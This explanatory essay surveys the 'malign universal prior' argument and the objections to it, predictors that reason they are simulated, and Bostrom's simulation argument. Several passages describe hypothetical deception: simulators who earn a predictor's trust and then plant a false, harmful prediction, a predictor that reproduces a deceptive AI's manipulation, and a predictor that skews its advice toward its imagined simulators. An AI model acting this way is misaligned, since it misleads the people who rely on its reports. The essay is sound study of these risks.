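The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the inhabitants of a simulation could also endanger whoever runs it. He considered an extremely powerful predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs and ignores how long they take to run.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four programs that could predict what somebody types next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and takes its prediction from them. The fourth program could be short enough to have significant weight, because very simple rules can produce a complicated world. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might specify a universe in which intelligent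 beings evolve. A program that fitted all the observations behind an important decision would need about a million bytes, so the extra universe might add little to its length.

If the inhabitants found that their physics was simple, they might realise that their behaviour could affect such a predictor. They could send it accurate predictions for years, so that their program kept its weight, and then send a false one when it would change an important decision. For example, they might correctly predict every hospital report up to that point and then predict that a dangerous antibiotic is safe.

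Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the program contains only the rules of the other universe and the inhabitants work out the deception themselves.

The simulated people's influence would depend on small differences in program length, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. If no other programs mattered, they would control a ninth of the prediction with a program three bits longer than the best honest one, and eight ninths with a program three bits shorter. Their program might be shorter because the honest one must single out one camera or keyboard in an entire universe. The simulated people would already be looking for important decisions, so their program might need to include less of that description.

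### Could they really do it?

*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* objects that the inhabitants can't see which part of their world the program reports to the predictor. In one example from the discussion, they face 3^80 equally likely sets of output rules, more than 10^38, and intelligence wouldn't help them guess. Christiano replied that most of these rules would produce nonsense and that the inhabitants could ignore them. They could also send signals in many ways at once, for example by building gigantic structures or causing events of unprecedented energy. They would never learn whether any of this worked, but their signals would only have to be easier to specify than an ordinary camera on Earth, which is also an odd thing for a short program to pick out.

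The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), points out that no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the inhabitants could neither use it nor simulate anyone who did. Practical predictors would favour fast programs, and a program that must simulate a whole universe before predicting one hospital report is extremely slow. A commenter replied that influencing a predictor may be easier than simulating it. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust without simulating the other nine.

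In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he once thought that if a sound method of prediction gave weight to the possibility of such simulators, people should too. He later saw a flaw in the method, Solomonoff induction. It doesn't assume that its predictor is part of the world it predicts, so it may overrate explanations in which somebody chose to simulate that predictor. He also lists many conditions for the simulators' attack to work. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and allow enormous amounts of computing, and they must care about universes they can never visit. The predictor would also give their program less weight as important moments passed without interference. He guesses that the attack probably wouldn't work in practice.

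These objections make the original scenario unlikely for any predictor that people could build, but a version that requires no other universe is harder to dismiss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers what might happen if people asked a predictor for a full solution to AI alignment from one year in the future. The predictor may predict that the most likely author of such a document is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers, and reproduce the manipulation. The imitation wouldn't be exact, but it could still be dangerous. Bengio's Scientist AI would have some protection, because it treats a document's contents as somebody's claims rather than as facts.

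### A predictor that thinks it is in a simulation

Matolcsi argues that Christiano's worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. In his story, people deciding whether to go to war with some aliens or give in to their demands ask an honest, superintelligent predictor whether each choice would leave their president satisfied in ten years. The predictor reasons that such moments take few resources to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It also expects the simulators to have values closer to the aliens', and to show it a satisfied president only if it favours giving in.

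Suppose that in the real world the president would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving in with 20% probability, but that the simulators would set these probabilities to 0% and 100% in their simulation. If the predictor is 99% sure that it is in the simulation, it will report a probability of 0.9% for war and 99.2% for giving in. People who followed its advice would give up territory because of simulations that may never have existed.

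Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is in the question people ask. They should ask which choice has better expected consequences rather than which is more likely to be followed by a satisfied president, because the decision affects whole planets if the world is real and very little if it is a brief simulation. He concedes that more ordinary problems with such predictors will probably matter more for now.

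### Are we in somebody's simulation?

The predictor in the story took its reasoning from Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors, almost none of the survivors run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

Suppose that a fraction p of civilisations gain the ability, and that those run N simulated histories each on average, with about as many people as a real history. The share of simulated people among everyone with experiences like ours is then

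pN / (pN + 1)

If p is 0.01 and N is 10,000, the share of people who are simulated is 99%. If N is 1, it is about 1%. Bostrom assumed that a computer can produce consciousness, and that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should base their confidence on that share. He suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, and didn't conclude that we are simulated.

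*Dreams of AIXI* tries to rule out the possibility that advanced minds would choose not to run simulations. Cannell argues that they will run them to choose their actions, whether or not they want to recreate history or entertain themselves. He imagined the first advanced civilisation in a galaxy finding planets with life and simulating how each would develop before deciding whether to intervene. We might be living in one of those simulations.

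This argument requires many simulations full of conscious people. Forecasts made with coarse equations would add nothing to N, even if a civilisation made a trillion of them. Cannell therefore has to claim that good planning requires simulating people in detail, which is doubtful for most decisions. The commenter who denied that simulation creates things added that a universe like ours is too small for AIXI's search, so any simulation of us run in such a universe would probably be partial and approximate.

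The simulation argument and the concern about mindcrime both assume that computations can be conscious and that advanced minds will run a great many conscious ones. If no computation can be conscious, simulated people can't suffer, and our own experience shows that we aren't simulated. If computations can be conscious but advanced civilisations avoid creating simulated people, there will be few such people, and we have less reason to think we are among them.

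If we were in a simulation that somebody ran to choose an action, it might end as soon as it had produced an answer. We couldn't tell from our memories how long it had been running, because it could have started from a recorded state. Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a short simulation whenever he writes about the subject, yet he wouldn't accept a $100 bet that he will soon see a sign of it. The money would be worthless if the simulation were about to end, and his choices matter far more if the world is real, so he acts almost entirely as if it is real.
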